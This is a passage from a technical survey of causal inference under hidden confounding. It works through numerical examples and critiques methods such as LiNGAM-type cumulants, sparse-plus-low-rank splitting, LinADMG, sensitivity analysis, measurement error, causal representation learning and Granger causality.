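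Cai and Hara resolve some swaps by choosing the graph with the fewest arrows. Under pure confounding, the two candidate effects are 0 and 2.4/1.25 = 1.92. An effect of 1.92 would need an arrow from X to Y and a hidden variable whose direct effect on Y exactly cancels its effect through X. An effect of 0 needs neither that arrow nor the cancellation, so the rule correctly selects it. Under partial confounding, both candidates have the same graph, so the rule finds the right arrows but cannot choose between effects of 1 and 2. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) proves that measuring a single proxy for the hidden variable makes the effect identifiable in some cases, even if the proxy itself affects X.

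These methods rely on cumulants, statistics that extend the variance to features such as asymmetry and heavy tails. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a normal distribution. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) arranges them in a matrix to find the direction of an effect, and Cai and Hara use the rank of such a matrix to count the hidden common causes of each pair of variables. By their formula, one hidden cause requires cumulants up to the fourth order, and two require cumulants up to the sixth. A sixth-order cumulant depends on sixth powers of the data, so a few extreme values can dominate it. If the noise is close to normal, the cumulants beyond the second are close to zero and the methods mostly fit chance variation.

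Some methods can detect certain violations of their assumptions. Li and Liu (2025), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations*, assume that every hidden variable has at least two "pure children". A pure child has the hidden variable as its only direct cause, and each of its descendants also has only one direct cause. They prove that when this assumption fails, their algorithm raises an error instead of returning a false graph. The proof relies on linear equations, non-Gaussian noise and correct test results. The two-variable example doesn't satisfy the assumption, because Li and Liu also require each hidden variable to have at least three neighbours in the graph and U has two.

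Nonlinear relations can provide similar information. *Causal Additive Models with Unobserved Causal Paths and Backdoor Paths* (Pham, Maeda and Shimizu, 2025) shows that when effects are nonlinear but additive, residuals can sometimes reveal the causal direction between two variables even if a hidden variable connects them.

### Splitting the inverse covariance

A few hidden variables that each affect many measured ones leave a recognisable pattern in the covariances. In a simple case from Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, one hidden variable affects four measured variables, none of which affects another. Four weights then determine all six covariances between the measured variables. Most sets of six covariances do not fit this model, so data can refute it. With only two measured variables, two weights determine a single covariance, so the model fits any data.

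Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, look for the pattern in the inverse of the covariance matrix. They prove that Σ⁻¹ = S + L, where:

- S = (I − B)ᵀN⁻¹(I − B) comes from the effects among the measured variables, and N is the diagonal matrix of their noise variances. S is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, if each variable has few direct causes.
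- L comes from the hidden variables. It may have no zeros at all, but its rank is at most the number of hidden variables, so a few columns determine the rest.

The algorithm fits S and L together, with one penalty for non-zero entries in S and another for the rank of L. It then treats the variable with the smallest diagonal entry in S as one that affects none of the others. That variable's row of S gives the effects of the other variables on it. The algorithm removes the variable and repeats the process until it has ordered them all.

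Yu and Honorio prove that the algorithm finds the correct arrows, and estimates every weight to within ε, if the number of cases n satisfies

n ≳ (1/ε²) × max{s log p, rp}

where p is the number of measured variables, r the number of hidden ones and s the number of arrows among the measured ones. The symbol ≳ leaves out constants. For 30 measured variables, 2 hidden ones and 60 arrows, s log p is about 204 and rp is 60, so the number of arrows matters more than the hidden variables do. The omitted constants include a factor of 960 squared, or nearly a million. The bound therefore describes how the need for data grows with the size of the problem, and it is no guide to how many cases to collect.

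The split is not unique if a hidden variable affects only a few measured ones, because L is then sparse too and looks like direct effects. In the two-variable example, the off-diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is −1, which belongs entirely to S if there is no confounding and entirely to L if there is pure confounding. Yu and Honorio exclude such cases by requiring S and L to be sufficiently different, but an analyst cannot check this condition without already knowing S and L.

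The inferred direction of the arrows depends on a further assumption about noise variances and so, as with NOTEARS, on the units. With no confounding, S has diagonal entries of 2 for X and 0.67 for Y. The algorithm correctly treats Y as the effect because its entry is smaller. Recording Y in units twice as large would raise its entry to 2.67, and the algorithm would reverse the arrow.

Yu and Honorio's simulations avoid both difficulties. Effects among the measured variables have weights of 1 or −1, the hidden variables have weights of only 0.25 or −0.25, and all noise terms have standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.12. With 10 to 30 measured variables and up to about 1,700 cases, their method recovered the arrows better than a similar method that ignores hidden variables. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence of how well it works with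 strong confounders or variables in arbitrary units.

### Data from several domains

A domain is a population, place or experimental condition from which some of the data come. If causal effects are the same in every domain but the noise differs, comparing domains can separate an effect from confounding.

Suppose that in a second domain the variance of X's own noise is higher by 2 and nothing else changes. Var(X) rises from 2 to 4. Cov(X, Y) rises from 3 to 6 with no confounding and to 5 with partial confounding, but stays at 3 with pure confounding. Dividing the change in the covariance by the change in Var(X) gives 1.5, 1 or 0, the correct effect in each case.

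The calculation requires knowing what changed. Under partial confounding, if the variance of U rises by 2 instead, Var(X) still rises to 4 but the covariance rises to 7. The same division then gives an effect of 2, although the true effect is 1.

Xu and colleagues turn the idea into a general method, LinADMG, which does not require non-Gaussian noise. It has three steps:

1. Use a representation-learning method, which can exploit differences between domains, to estimate how the noise terms mix to produce the measured variables.
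2. Use the absence of cycles to find B, as in LiNGAM.
3. Calculate the noise terms from B, and draw a double-headed arrow between two variables if their noise terms are dependent.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the first step identifies the noise terms, the method finds every direct effect and draws no false double-headed arrows. To guarantee that it finds every true double-headed arrow, they must also assume that hidden influences do not cancel. For example, suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent and normal with equal variances, and two noise terms equal U₁ + U₂ and U₁ − U₂. These noise terms are independent even though they share both hidden causes, so step 3 would miss the confounding.

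The method depends mostly on its first step. Xu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this step, each of which assumes a particular kind of difference between domains, such as rescaled noise or interventions on hidden variables. In simulations with linear effects, LinADMG was generally more accurate than its competitors when the domains differed in the way it assumed. The main comparison used mostly Gaussian noise, which lacks the information that LiNGAM-type competitors need. Those competitors did considerably better in a separate test where the noise was non-Gaussian and no pair of variables had both a direct effect and a hidden common cause.

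Xu and colleagues ran a harder test with causalAssembly, a simulator based on a real manufacturing line. They generated 18 domains of 5,000 cases each and hid the first station's variables and half of the second station's. This left 17 measured variables, with 25 arrows and 54 double-headed arrows among them. The table shows F1 for two versions of LinADMG.

| Equations | Version | F1 for arrows | F1 for double-headed arrows |
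|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nonlinear | diagGMM | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Original, nonlinear | MuDoNLL | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Replaced by linear ones | diagGMM | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Replaced by linear ones | MuDoNLL | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The scores for double-headed arrows are less impressive than they look because these arrows are so common. Drawing one between each of the 136 pairs of the 17 variables would score 0.57, and only diagGMM on linear data clearly beat that. On the original equations, the method found almost none of the direct effects, which Xu and colleagues attribute largely to strong nonlinearity. Effects that differ between domains would also violate the method's assumptions, since no single B would then be correct.

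### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who has no instrument, no useful non-Gaussianity and only one domain can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Sensitivity analysis answers this question without choosing among the models. In the version that Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published in 2020, which Strezhnev sets out, two shares describe the confounder's strength:

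- R²ₓ is the share of the variance of X that U explains.
- R²ᵧ is the share that U explains of the variance of Y left over after regressing Y on X.

The omitted-variable formula then becomes

|bias| = √(R²ᵧ × R²ₓ/(1 − R²ₓ)) × SD(residual of Y)/SD(X)

Under partial confounding, U explains 50% of the variance of X and 33% of the residual variance of Y, and the formula gives a bias of 0.5. Under pure confounding, the shares are 78% and 84%, and the bias is 1.5. All three models fit the covariances equally well, but the pure confounding model, in which X has no effect on Y, requires a hidden variable that explains most of the variance of both.

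The robustness value condenses this into one number, the share that a confounder would have to explain of both X and the residual of Y to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If X explains a share R² of the variance of Y, and f² = R²/(1 − R²), then

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here R² is 0.75 and f² is 3, so the robustness value is 79%. Reducing the effect from 1.5 to 1 would take a confounder that explains only 43% of each. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study at the travel company Booking.com, points out that a confounder below the robustness value on both counts cannot explain away the estimate.

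Whether such a confounder exists is a separate question. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone cannot refute even the assumption that the bias is zero. Analysts therefore often compare the hidden confounder with a measured one. In an example in *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an estimated effect survives a hidden confounder twice as strong as the measured variable "female". This is reassuring only if no unmeasured variable is likely to matter much more than "female" does. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, point out that such comparisons can also mislead when the omitted variables are correlated with the measured controls. This is often the case in practice. Motivation, for example, is correlated with education.

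The robustness value can also mislead when many people share the same value of X. Strezhnev reanalysed a study of whether living in a county exposed to rising seas increases support for climate policy. Everyone in a county has the same exposure, so a confounder can explain only differences between counties, which make up 32% of the unexplained variation in individual support. The usual calculation also allows the confounder to explain differences within counties, and gives a robustness value of 7.4%. Strezhnev's correction raises it to 12.7%.

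Sensitivity analysis can be combined with the other methods, since their assumptions may also be slightly wrong. *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (Yen, 2026) applies it to instrumental variable estimates from an experiment on a US job-training programme. The estimated benefits were robust to omitted variables for women but fragile for men.

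## Hidden confounders and badly chosen variables: two problems that look alike

In a linear model, correlated errors are the usual sign of a hidden common cause, but they can also appear because the analyst recorded the wrong quantities. The causal representation problem arises when a model's variables are not the quantities on which causes act. It can look identical to confounding in the data but needs a different remedy.

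Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out that most work on causality takes the right variables as given. They write the general case as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

where S₁ to Sₙ are the causal variables, X is what somebody recorded, and G is an unknown function that mixes them. In a photograph of a hand holding up a cube, X is the pixels, while the causal variables include the positions of the fingers and the cube. If one finger moves and the cube falls, only two positions change, but a great many pixels do. A causal graph over the pixels would be of little use, because nothing anybody can do to the hand sets one pixel and leaves the rest alone.

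The problem also arises when the data are a few ordinary numbers. A variable may be a sum of parts with different effects, a noisy measurement, or a snapshot of processes that run at different speeds.

### Sums of parts with different effects

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that total cholesterol is related to heart disease and recommend lowering it. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol has two parts. In the example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it.

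| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people whose total happens to be medium, 61% have heart disease. If someone sets the total to medium, the risk becomes 10% or 80%, depending on which part they raise. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention an ambiguous manipulation. A randomised trial would correctly measure the effect of one particular drug or diet, but its data wouldn't show that another way of reaching the same total has the opposite effect.

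Methods that allow for hidden common causes can fail here too. Suppose HDL also affects a second disease and LDL a third. These two diseases are independent, but each is related to total cholesterol, and they become dependent once we condition on it. FCI therefore treats total cholesterol as a collider, and the arrowheads it places at total cholesterol mean that total cholesterol causes neither disease. That would be correct if total cholesterol were a separate quantity with HDL and LDL as its hidden causes. But total cholesterol can't be raised without raising HDL or LDL, and raising HDL from low to high increases the risk of the second disease from 20% to 90%.

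Spirtes and Scheines list the 12 possible effects among total cholesterol and the three diseases. The correct answer from the data is "can't tell" for 6 of them if every manipulation is unambiguous, and for 10 once they allow for ambiguous manipulations.

Using a sum as a variable causes no problem if only the total affects the outcome. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, whatever the total is made up of. Setting the total to medium then gives a risk of 30% whichever combination produces it, and one can learn this from the data. The ordinary faithfulness assumption rules out such a case, because the equal risks for the two kinds of medium total create an independence that the graph doesn't imply. Spirtes and Scheines therefore had to modify the assumption.

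A causal abstraction is a simple model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. In the second version, total cholesterol is a good abstraction for predicting heart disease, but still not for predicting the disease that depends on HDL alone. Usually an expert proposes an abstraction and then tests it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) instead gives conditions for learning one directly from detailed measurements.

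Variables in other fields may have the same defect as total cholesterol. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, asks whether psychological traits such as extraversion are mixtures of several traits, and whether brain researchers combine small regions into large ones correctly. He also considers pairs of particles whose positions are independent and don't affect each other. Suppose we describe each pair by the first particle's position and the sum of the two positions. These new variables have a correlation of 0.71 if the positions have equal variance. A push on the first particle is an intervention on one variable in the original description, but on both variables in the new one.

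### Noisy measurements

Dai, Spirtes and Zhang (2022), in *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error*, use the chain factory emissions → air quality → lung health. Emissions and lung health are independent given the true air quality, but researchers have only a reading of fine particles in the air. Zhang, in *Practical issues*, a set of lecture slides, works out what happens if each link in such a chain has correlation ρ and only the middle variable is recorded with error. Let γ² be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. The correlation between the two ends, given the recorded middle, is then

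ρ²γ² / (1 + γ² − ρ²)

The table shows the results for ρ = 0.8.

| Error variance ÷ true variance | Emissions and recorded air quality | Emissions and lung health, given recorded air quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

As the error grows, a true link looks weaker and a false one looks stronger. With enough data, PC would keep an edge between emissions and lung health for any nonzero error.

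Errors in all three records can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that each link has a true correlation of 0.5 and that half the variance of every record is error. The measured correlation is then 0.25 between neighbouring records and 0.125 between the two ends. With 100 cases, a test at the 5% level detects the larger correlation about 70% of the time and the smaller one about 25%. If PC finds both neighbouring correlations but misses the one between the ends, it may treat air quality as a collider. Dai and colleagues warn that an analyst might then infer that lung cancer causes air pollution.

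True air quality is a hidden common cause of the particle reading and of lung health, and FCI is designed to handle hidden common causes. It can correctly report that the reading doesn't cause lung disease, because changing a recorded number doesn't affect anyone's lungs. But this result is only about the reading, and the researchers want to know whether the air itself causes lung disease.

If researchers knew the variance of each measurement error, they could subtract it from the variance of the recorded variable and run PC on the corrected covariances, but they usually don't know it. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which the covariances or higher-order statistics of the data still determine some or all of the true graph.

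Dai and colleagues assume linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, and look for combinations of records in which the shared causes cancel. If air quality affects lung health with weight b, then b × (air record) − (lung record) contains only measurement errors and the noise in lung health, so it is independent of the emissions record. Neither the air record nor the lung record is independent of any combination of the other two in this way, which identifies emissions as the start of the chain. With one record per variable, the method recovers groups of variables in causal order, but not always the order within a group. With two records per variable, a related method recovers the whole graph, so a second air monitor could be more useful than many extra readings from the first.

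Measurement error and hidden causes also have an exact mathematical link. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (Yang, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2022) compares linear models of the two kinds by their mixing matrices, which give the weight of every independent noise term in every variable. Suppose a hidden H affects X₁ and X₂. If we reverse both arrows, X₁ and X₂ affect a third variable, which we now treat as measured with error. The second model's mixing matrix is the transpose of the first's, with rows and columns swapped. A proof that the matrix determines the graph in one kind of model therefore carries over to the other. The two models need not fit the same data, since their arrows point in opposite directions.

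### A snapshot of processes that run at different speeds

*Realization of Causal Representation Learning to Adjust Confounding Bias in Latent Space* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a drug that should take 30 days to reach its full effect. One patient needs 20 days and another needs 50. If the effect builds up steadily and doesn't stop at 100%, then on day 30 the first patient has reached 30/20 = 150% of the full effect and the second 30/50 = 60%. The variable "improvement by day 30" therefore mixes how much the drug does with how fast it works.

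To see what a linear model makes of this, suppose half of all patients have a speed of 1.5 and half have a speed of 0.6, and a trial records two symptoms on day 30:

- Symptom 1 = speed × dose + noise
- Symptom 2 = speed × dose + noise

The two noise terms are independent, each with variance 0.3. The dose is random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a negative dose stands for a drug with the opposite effect. The recorded data do not include speed.

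Regressing either symptom on the dose gives a slope of 1.05, the correct average effect on day 30. The remaining error is (speed − 1.05) × dose + noise. Its first term, ±0.45 × dose, is the same for both symptoms, so the errors have covariance 0.45² = 0.2025. Each error has variance 0.5025, so their correlation is 0.40.

Now suppose instead that everybody responds at the same speed, and a hidden variable U with variance 1 affects both symptoms:

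- Symptom 1 = 1.05 × dose + 0.45U + noise
- Symptom 2 = 1.05 × dose + 0.45U + noise

The slope, the error variances and the error covariance are the same as before, so no method that uses only the covariance matrix can distinguish the two models. An analyst who assumes causal sufficiency will make the same mistake with either. Regressing symptom 2 on the dose and symptom 1 gives symptom 1 a weight of 0.40, which wrongly suggests that relieving symptom 1 by other means would also relieve symptom 2.

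The models differ in how the error covariance depends on the dose. At dose d, it is 0.2025 × d² if speeds differ, but 0.2025 at every dose if there is a hidden U.

| Dose | Error covariance (correlation) if speeds differ | Error covariance (correlation) with a hidden U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 0.20 (0.40) |
| 1 | 0.20 (0.40) | 0.20 (0.40) |
| 2 | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.20 (0.40) |

A single covariance matrix averages over all the doses, which hides this pattern. An analyst can recover it by multiplying each patient's two errors together and checking whether the product tends to grow with the square of the dose. A placebo group makes the check easy, because a difference in speed has no effect on patients who receive no drug.

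The check is impossible in some trials. If the only doses are −1 and 1, the square of the dose never varies. If U also takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, the two models produce the same data, and no statistical test can distinguish them.

The difference matters for treatment. Suppose a doctor wants an improvement of 1.05 by day 30. If speeds differ, fast patients need a dose of 0.7 and slow patients need 1.75. If there is a hidden U instead, every patient needs a dose of 1.

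The distinction also affects how researchers should fix the model. If the drug works at different speeds in different patients, they can follow each patient until it has reached its full effect, on day 20 or day 50. Improvement then equals dose + noise for everybody, and the errors are uncorrelated. If U is something like diet, waiting won't remove its influence, so the researchers will have to measure it.

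By the standard definition, speed is a hidden common cause of the two symptoms on day 30, so the contrast is between two kinds of hidden cause, one of which disappears when researchers choose better variables. The size of the false signal depends on details of the drug. Later in their paper, Li and colleagues put the fast patient at 100% instead of 150%, which is correct if the effect stops once it is complete. The correlation between the errors would then be only 0.12.

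### Li and colleagues' argument

The two-speed example is a simplified test of a broader argument by Li and colleagues. Its premises are:

1. An ordinary structural equation relates A at one time to B at a later time, with a gap that the analyst fixes in advance.
2. People respond at different speeds, so the value of B after a fixed gap is only a correlate of A. The causal effect is the change that A must bring about, whatever the date.
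3. Standard models attribute the remaining differences between people to a hidden variable, such as age or some other bodily feature.
4. In a graph with many arrows, no single set of gaps suits everybody, and the errors accumulate from one arrow to the next.

Li and colleagues call the resulting error "causal representation bias". They argue that it requires confounding, effects that unfold on more than one timeline, and individuals who differ in the relative speeds of those effects. A timeline is a sequence of equal time steps along which one effect unfolds. If every effect unfolds half as fast in one patient as in another, the two patients don't count as different, because the relative speeds are the same.

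The main example is a doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient's LDL cholesterol is high. The statin lowers LDL, which in the example reduces the patient's risk of type 2 diabetes. The disease may develop over years, while the drug takes about a month to work. A model that predicts the risk from earlier LDL, statin use and blood pressure has to use fixed time gaps for all these effects, even though their relative speeds differ from patient to patient.

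Suppose doctors prescribing the two-speed drug see that some patients are improving slowly and give them a dose of 2, while fast patients receive a dose of 1. On day 30 the slow patients have improved by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the fast ones by 1.5. Regressing improvement on dose gives a slope of −0.3, so the drug appears to do harm although a higher dose helps every patient. When doses were random, the average slope was correct despite the hidden differences in speed. Here speed affects both the dose and the outcome, which produces ordinary omitted-variable bias.

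As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose the do-DAG, a causal graph whose arrows represent effects without dates. Each timeline becomes a separate axis, and stretching or shrinking the arrows adapts the general graph to one person. To build the graph, they train an autoencoder, a neural network that converts its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Each variable gets its own code, and other networks learn the effect of one code on another, one arrow at a time.

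The first premise is true of many simple models, but not of structural causal models in general, whose equations can include several dates or the time since treatment. The second premise is the weakest. Improvement by day 30 is a valid effect, and if the dose is random, the slope of 1.05 correctly predicts how setting the dose changes average improvement by that day. The notation do(A) specifies how A gets its value, but not when somebody measures B. Li and colleagues can prefer the completed effect as a variable, and it is the better choice for many purposes, but the effect on day 30 is still causal.

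From the third premise, Li and colleagues argue that causal representation bias usually appears in ordinary models as unobserved confounding, and that the preference for linear models adds to the confusion. The two-speed example supports this claim for models that rely on covariances, but it also suggests that the three conditions are too narrow. The example has a random dose and one drug with one timeline, yet the errors have a correlation of 0.40. Li and colleagues state that ordinary equations are valid with only one timeline. This holds for the average slope, but not for the assumption of independent errors.

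### The hydrology experiment and the 2023 successor

Li and colleagues tested their method on 60 years of simulated daily records for one watershed in Minnesota, generated by a standard hydrology program. The records covered ten groups of variables, such as snowpack, soil water and streamflow. The autoencoder accurately reconstructed every group except groundwater storage. The network also predicted streamflow well from surface runoff and the two other flows that feed it. A search procedure then added causal links one by one, in an order that matched the link strengths hydrologists expect, and it did better than a fast version of GES.

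This shows that the codes retain the information in the variables and can support predictions along known causal links. It is much weaker evidence that the method can discover causes, because the candidate links all follow the same fixed order of the variables as the true links, so the search never had to determine the direction of a link.

The experiment also didn't test the argument about speed. The method is meant to carry a model from one watershed to another, or from one patient to another. Here a watershed corresponds to a patient, and Li and colleagues say the bias cannot arise when all the data come from a single individual. The experiment used only one watershed, so there was no bias to remove. They acknowledge that they did not compare watersheds and had no access to patient records for this study.

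Li and Li (2023), in *Relation-First Modeling Paradigm for Causal Representation Learning toward the Development of AGI*, extend the argument from causes to outcomes. A conventional flood model might use one day's rainfall to predict the water level seven days later. But the flood may peak on the eighth or ninth day, so Li and Li would treat the week-long storm and the flood's rise and fall as whole processes. They write the outcome as do(Y) to mark it as a process with its own timing, and they describe the use of hidden confounders as an attempt to compensate for models that omit this timing.

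That may be true of some hidden confounders, as the two-speed example shows, but it can't be true of all of them. In the job-training example, a complete record of when each person found work would not remove the influence of motivation.

### Speed as an ordinary effect modifier

A statistician might reply that none of this is new, because speed is a hidden effect modifier, a variable that changes the size of another variable's effect. Cox and Wermuth (2004), in *Causality*, already stressed that analysts should consider effect modifiers, including unobserved ones. Structural causal models can also represent them. Schölkopf and colleagues write a general equation as Y = f(X, V), where the hidden variable V determines which function of X applies. Speed is a simple example of V. Spirtes also notes that individuals in a population can have different parameters.

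Standard methods can also estimate such a model. Zhang's slides include the case Y = X × E, where E is noise. If X and E are both positive, taking logarithms gives log Y = log X + log E, and methods for additive noise apply. The two-speed example also has additive noise, so logarithms don't fully separate its parts, but a random-coefficient model would work. This is a regression that allows each person a different slope and estimates the average slope and how much the slopes vary. With measurements on days 10, 20 and 30, an analyst could also estimate each patient's speed. Apart from noise, a fast patient on a dose of 1 would show improvements of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and a slow one 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

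Li and colleagues could answer that an analyst has to suspect the modifier before modelling it. The output of a structure-learning program that uses only a covariance matrix will not point to the modifier, and an analyst who sees a double-headed arrow there will look for a missing variable instead of a better measurement schedule. A graph with 16 arrows, as in the hydrology simulation, could also have 16 different speeds, far more than an analyst can estimate for each individual from most datasets. A variable such as "share of the full effect reached so far" might then allow one simple rule for everybody.

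The objection refutes the claim that ordinary causal models can't handle speed. The answer to it still matters in practice, because the usual software doesn't test for differences in speed. But that is a reason to check whether errors vary with the dose and to measure people more than once. It doesn't show that a new kind of causal graph is needed, and Li and colleagues' experiment didn't compare theirs with a random-coefficient model.

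### What it takes to learn causal variables from raw data

In the medical examples, a researcher who knows the subject can name a better variable, but nobody can do this by hand for millions of pixels. Causal representation learning tries to automatically recover the causal variables S₁ to Sₙ from the recorded X.

Passive records of a single, unchanging situation are not enough to identify the underlying variables. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and (S₁ − S₂)/√2 are also independent and normal with variance 1, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the right one. LiNGAM avoids this problem by assuming linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. Schölkopf and colleagues note that if G can be any nonlinear function, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well.

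An intervention can help us choose between the two pairs. Suppose somebody raises the variance of S₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves S₂ unchanged. In the first pair, only one variable changes and the two remain independent. In the second, both variances rise to 2 and the correlation becomes 0.5. If we expect an intervention to affect few causal mechanisms at a time, we should prefer the first pair. Schölkopf and colleagues call this expectation the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. We can use it to separate only variables that sometimes change separately, so if a camera and its lamp always move together, we cannot tell which of them altered the picture.

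Differences between environments or changes over time can serve the same purpose, even without deliberate intervention. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) compares iCReN, the method it proposes, with other methods for time series.

| Method | What separates the variables | Finds causal links within one time step? |
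|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Changes in the noise over time or between conditions | No |
| iCITRIS | Interventions on known variables | Yes |
| IDOL | Few causal links and varied dependence on the past | Yes |
| iCReN | Changes in the noise that go with a recorded label, such as the season | Yes |

For iCReN, Yamada and colleagues prove that the data determine each hidden variable, apart from harmless ambiguities in its label and scale. The proof's requirements are demanding. With five hidden variables and four dependencies among them within a time step, it needs at least 14 sufficiently different combinations of condition and previous state. It also assumes that the hidden variables are themselves causally sufficient.

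### Tests of causal representation learning

With simulated images, researchers can check the learned variables against the true ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, kept the causal constraints of two methods fixed and varied the training task, such as reconstructing the image or matching two views of the same scene. They measured the mean correlation between learned and true variables, which is 1 for perfect recovery. It ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 for images with 7 causal variables and from 0.08 to 0.36 for videos with 57. A second measure, R², stayed between 0.69 and 0.94. This suggests that the networks kept most of the information about the causal variables but mixed the variables together, which is enough for prediction but not for working out what a change to one variable would do.

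Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested causal representation learning methods on real equipment, the light tunnel that also served as a benchmark for structure learning. The methods had to recover five causal variables from photographs and, in some cases, sensor readings. These variables were the brightness of a red, a green and a blue light and the angles of two polarising filters. They also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel.

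| Method | Extra information it received | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | A separate set of images for an intervention on each variable | Mean correlation 0.29 | Mean correlation 0.89 |
| Multiview | Groups of measurements that share some causes | Recovered the colours but not the angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | Which variable somebody had changed at each step | R² of 0.09 | R² of 0.12 |

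None of the methods consistently recovered the five variables. An ordinary network trained on the correct answers could read all five settings from the photographs, so the information was there. The contrastive method worked fairly well in simulation, but on real images it returned a very different causal graph in each of its five runs. Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to noise in the way causes produce images, which its implementation assumes is absent. The proof for iCReN also assumes that the hidden variables determine the observations exactly.

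The multiview method's one success was unexpected, since the sensor readings it used for the colours violate one of its assumptions. For the angles, it had almost perfect sensor readings but failed to find the same information in the photographs. Both this method and CITRIS did about as badly on simulated data as on real data, so real-world noise can't be the main reason for their failure. Gamella and colleagues couldn't rule out unsuitable network designs or too little data as causes. They also ran CITRIS without a selection step that its developers had used, because that step requires the true values of the causal variables.

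Failure in such a simple apparatus is a bad sign for harder cases. Success would have been weaker evidence, because the experimenters set the lights and filters themselves, following a causal model that suited each method. The test therefore covered only the step from causes to measurements. In a hospital or a factory, the assumptions about the causes could also fail, and there is still little evidence from such places. In 2026, Yamada and colleagues showed that iCReN recovered the causal variables in synthetic data, but on real data they tested only whether its representations helped with forecasting.

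## What order in time shows and what it leaves open

FCI leaves many edge endpoints undetermined, and the order of events is one of the few kinds of extra information that often come with the data. If X happened on Monday and Y on Tuesday, then Y did not cause X. Of the three models at the start, which all give X and Y a correlation of 0.5, this order rules out the one in which Y causes X. It doesn't rule out the one in which a hidden U causes both, because U may have acted on Sunday and affected X before Y.

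In FCI's notation, knowing that X precedes Y justifies the arrowhead in X o→ Y but leaves the circle at X. We learn that setting Y would not change X, but nothing about how setting X would affect Y, which is usually what people collected the data to find out.

Even this limited conclusion requires the right dates. Suppose a disease begins in January, makes a patient too tired to exercise in February, and is diagnosed in March. If the medical record dates the disease from its diagnosis, the lack of exercise appears to come first. The order of two values also doesn't settle which of two series affects the other. If X and Y are measured daily, Monday's X could have been affected by Sunday's Y, even though it couldn't have been affected by Tuesday's.

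### Granger causality

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, based a statistical definition of causation on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. X causes Y in this sense if forecasts of Y that use all the information in the universe up to now have a smaller error variance than forecasts that use the same information without X's past.

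Nobody has all the information in the universe, so Granger replaced it with a specified set of recorded series and considered only linear forecasts. *Granger causality*, a later article on the concept, notes that testing the idea by dropping variables from a limited set has drawbacks of its own. With two series and m past values of each, the test compares two regressions:

- Restricted: Yₜ = a₀ + a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₘYₜ₋ₘ + error
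- Full: the same, plus b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₘXₜ₋ₘ

Let RSS be the sum of squared errors of a regression and n the number of time steps. The test statistic is

F = [(RSS restricted − RSS full)/m] / [RSS full/(n − 2m − 1)]

A large F means that X's past improves the forecast by more than chance would explain, and the analyst concludes that X Granger-causes Y. Swapping X and Y tests the other direction. If F is large in both tests, Granger calls this feedback.

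Granger warned that leaving out a relevant series can produce spurious causality. *Causal-learn* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library for structure learning, lists three conditions under which Granger causality can count as causation: no hidden confounding process, data sampled at the right frequency for the causes, and no effects within a single time step. The library includes the Granger test, but the paper describes it as a tool for "statistical but not causal" analysis.

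Granger's test can also miss real causes. Suppose a perfectly regular tide lifts a moored boat after a short delay. The boat's past heights already predict its next height exactly, so the tide's past adds nothing to the prediction. Granger acknowledged that, under his definition, a series that is exactly predictable from its own past cannot have any cause other than that past.

### A hidden driver with two delays

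Rain falls on a range of hills that feeds two separate rivers. It raises the first river, X, after one day and the second, Y, after two. Nobody measures the rain, U. As deviations from their averages, the levels are:

- Xₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + noise
- Yₜ = Uₜ₋₂ + noise

U is white noise, meaning that its values on different days are independent. U and both noise terms have variance 1. Neither river affects the other.

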